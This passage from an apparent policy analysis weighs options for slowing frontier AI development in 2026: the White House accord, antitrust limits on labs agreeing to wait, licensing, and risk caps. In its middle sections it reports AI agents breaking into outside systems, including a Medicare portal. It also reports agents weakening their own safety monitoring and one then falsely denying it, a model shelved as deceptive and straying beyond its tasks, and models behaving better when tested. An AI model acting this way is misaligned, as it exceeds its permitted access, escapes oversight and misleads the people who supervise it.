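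He wants the law to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of that, and the race models would lead us to expect a shorter wait from a lab acting alone.

### The White House accord

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that a company training frontier models should set up:

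1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. A separate team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

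The accord imposes no penalties or regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president said that the administration preferred to work with the companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The accord could improve visibility more for a company's directors than for the public. An outside auditor might well find a fault that managers had missed or hidden, but would report it to the company's own board. If the directors ignored the report, the accord would not ensure that a regulator found out. The accord also does not limit the speed of development, and in Gan's race model, audits without such a limit leave most of the danger in place.

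The signatories disagreed about whether the accord was enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. The accord allows for later laws. In June, after Trump signed an order setting up an AI working group, the head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had already warned that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (*FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026).

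### Why labs can't simply agree to wait

Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's support. The main antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually rule against competitors who agree to limit output without considering whether the agreement did any good. If five labs agreed to release no new models before June, they would be withholding a product that customers wanted to buy. Customers could sue for three times any loss they could prove.

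A safety motive is a weak defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception.

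Other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Courts judge shared research and technical standards by their overall effect on competition, so labs that warned each other about a new hacking method would be on safer legal ground than labs that agreed on release dates. A lab can also slow down alone, and labs can lobby together for a law that slows all of them. If Congress passed that law, the labs would need no antitrust exemption, because each would be obeying the government rather than a deal with its rivals. A slowdown they agreed on privately would probably need one.

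AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A narrower bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would protect only the sharing of information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Altman said OpenAI didn't have to wait for an exemption or a new law to work on safety (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

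The best argument for an exemption is speed. Congress may take years to pass a safety law, but a few companies could agree on a delay within weeks. The companies also know which stages of their work are most dangerous.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse. An exemption could serve the labs. Suppose five labs each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model, and all agree to wait six months. Each postpones that spending and keeps selling its current model, and no customer can leave for a better one. The labs benefit from the delay even if nobody uses it to make AI safer.

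Companies have also been accused of using joint safety work to avoid making improvements. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, filed in 1969, the Justice Department claimed that the four largest American carmakers had used a joint research program to conspire since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the claim was true.

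Congress could reduce this danger by exempting only agreements that the government approves, that cover the pace of development and not prices, and that expire after a fixed time. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, already gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they carry out certain government-sponsored agreements. But Congress wrote that law mainly to increase supplies in an emergency, so a court might not let labs use it to hold back a product.

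### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI's record in 2026 shows what several labs did under almost no federal regulation, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do under a strong licensing authority.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Basu cites a New York Times report that executives, who had the power to act, had dismissed employees' warnings months before the first break-ins. Pressure from rivals may explain why they didn't act, but PG&E neglected its pipelines even though it had no rivals.

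Competition may have made the cause easier to identify after the Hugging Face break-in became public in July. Meta disclosed an incident in August, and by September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude got into other organizations' systems without permission. Labs had let models reach the internet from tests that were supposed to be isolated. With only one developer, a regulator would have struggled to tell whether the fault lay in its management or in common ways of testing AI. Being able to compare labs didn't prevent the incidents, however, because several had made similar mistakes.

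In one of OpenAI's cases, one of its agents broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the break-in happened in June and that the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

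Australia could not investigate a breach it didn't know about. California's 15-day reporting rule mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it may not have applied. Even if it had, the lab would have reported to California, not Australia. Competition gives a lab a reason to keep quiet about a breach, since customers may leave if they hear about it. A monopolist could be just as secretive for fear of losing its license. A legal duty to tell victims promptly would address this more directly than changing the number of labs.

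OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that this training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

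No American regulator could have ordered either pause. OpenAI lost time in both while its rivals kept working. Competition made that loss more damaging, but OpenAI paused anyway. The September pause might have done more good if other labs had learned of it immediately, but OpenAI didn't publish its account until November, after the pause was over. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm is more willing to hold back when it can see that its rival is doing the same.

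In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its assigned tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

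OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is the best example from 2026 of a lab putting safety ahead of a release. OpenAI found the problem through its own tests and made the decision itself. By shelving the model, it risked losing customers who wanted a newer one to Anthropic or Google, while a monopolist's customers would have had to wait. But competition may also have given OpenAI a reason to shelve it, because a business worried about deceptive agents could buy from someone else.

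OpenAI's tests didn't solve the wider problem. On October 20, the company described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. A regulator that relied on the company's monitoring records would have had the same gap in its evidence, whether it supervised one lab or several.

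### Labs that test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. The Claude models were also worse than o3 at resisting some attempts to get around their safeguards.

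Each company had published a result that made its rival look good in some respects, which suggests that they weren't just advertising. But neither company could make the other fix anything, and the tests covered models that customers were already using, so even an alarming result would have come too late to stop a release.

Musk has suggested giving competitors a week or two to review each new model before its release. He argues that government officials often lack the technical knowledge to judge a model, while competitors have it and also have "an incentive to keep the others honest". The same incentive could lead competitors to exaggerate a model's flaws. Bell, for example, was an expert on telephones but also had a commercial reason to find fault with the Hush-A-Phone. A regulator could ask rival labs for evidence but make the decision itself, as the FCC eventually did with telephone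 equipment.

Evaluators who work inside several labs could provide some of the same comparisons without handing trade secrets to a competitor. Amodei modeled this idea on bank supervision, in which government examiners sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Under his proposal, the evaluators would examine both a lab's finished models and how it trains them. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. But a lab that admits evaluators voluntarily can send them away, and they may hesitate to criticize a company that controls their access.

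Hassabis has proposed a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. The new body would design and run tests for dangers to national security. He expects the labs would have to fund it, because it would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. That money could solve the staffing problem the FCC had with Bell, but it would make the body depend on the companies it judged. A compulsory fee set by law would be safer than contributions that a lab could withdraw.

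### Binding rules for several labs

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal law. Labs would have to assess severe risks, protect their models from theft, and hire an independent auditor every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

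CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. The developer would decide, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. If labs submitted 20 models in a year and CAISI had time for only 12, labs could release the other eight without an evaluation. A company that disliked evaluations would therefore have a reason to lobby for a smaller CAISI budget.

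The plan's reporting rule also has a gap, because it covers only serious incidents "involving deployed models". Many of the events that alarmed people in 2026 happened while labs were testing models. Read literally, the rule might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, which happened the following month. OpenAI does propose regular outside assessments of how labs use models internally, which could catch some of these problems.

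Amodei's November essay goes further, calling for risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside the labs, the 60-to-90-day wait, and a rule that a model's safety must keep up with its abilities. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that a government agency could block a model's training as well as its release, and considers this close to a license to train.

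Licensing would give the government much of the control it would have over a monopoly. An agency could stop one lab's training run while the others kept serving customers, so its threat to do so would be more credible than the same threat against a monopoly. But the agency would have to treat the labs equally. If it delayed one lab by 90 days and let an equally dangerous rival continue, the delayed lab would have good reason to suspect favoritism. The government could also use such delays to punish a company it disliked. Amodei asks for a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

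In September Amodei suggested either limiting the computing power labs use for capability research or setting limits based on what a model can do. He now prefers the second option, because a lab can meet such limits by making a model safer. This option is harder to enforce, because an inspector can count chips but has to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. A model that can detect when someone is testing it may also behave better than usual.

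On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published one that also called for shared limits on AI's abilities. Labs would raise the limits only after proving that their safeguards worked. But Parekh notes that their essay didn't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

Under the AI Futures Project's plan, outside assessors would estimate how likely each lab is to cause a catastrophe, and the government would cap that risk. If the cap were 0.5% a year and the assessors put a lab's risk at 2%, the lab would have to slow down or improve its safeguards until the estimate fell to the cap. The government wouldn't have to decide in advance which safety methods to require.

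The rule would be only as good as the risk estimates, and experience would correct them slowly. A lab with a true risk of 1% a year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. At 5% a year the chance is still 60%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be poor evidence that the lower estimate was right. Assessors chosen by the labs would feel pressure to please them, so the government should assign the assessors. The cap would also depend on the number of labs. If each lab's risk were independent, five labs at 0.5% a year would together pose a risk of about 2.5% a year.

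The group doesn't think domestic rules are enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, but the American lead over China is much shorter. This argument applies equally to an American monopoly. The group would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

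| Option | Main power over labs | Legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None; companies check themselves and hire outside auditors | Signed, but not legally binding |
| Antitrust exemption | None; it would let labs agree to slow down | Companies have asked for it; the Trump administration has criticized the request |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Compulsory evaluation, without power to block a release | Not federal law; state laws contain some of its duties |
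| Licensing, or Amodei's similar plan | An agency could block training or release | No American law; the EU can restrict a model's access to its market |
| AI Futures Project's risk cap | The government could limit each lab's estimated risk | Proposal only |

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals met a "chilly reception" outside his company. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Parekh expects them to try to pass a broad AI law. Trump could veto it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.
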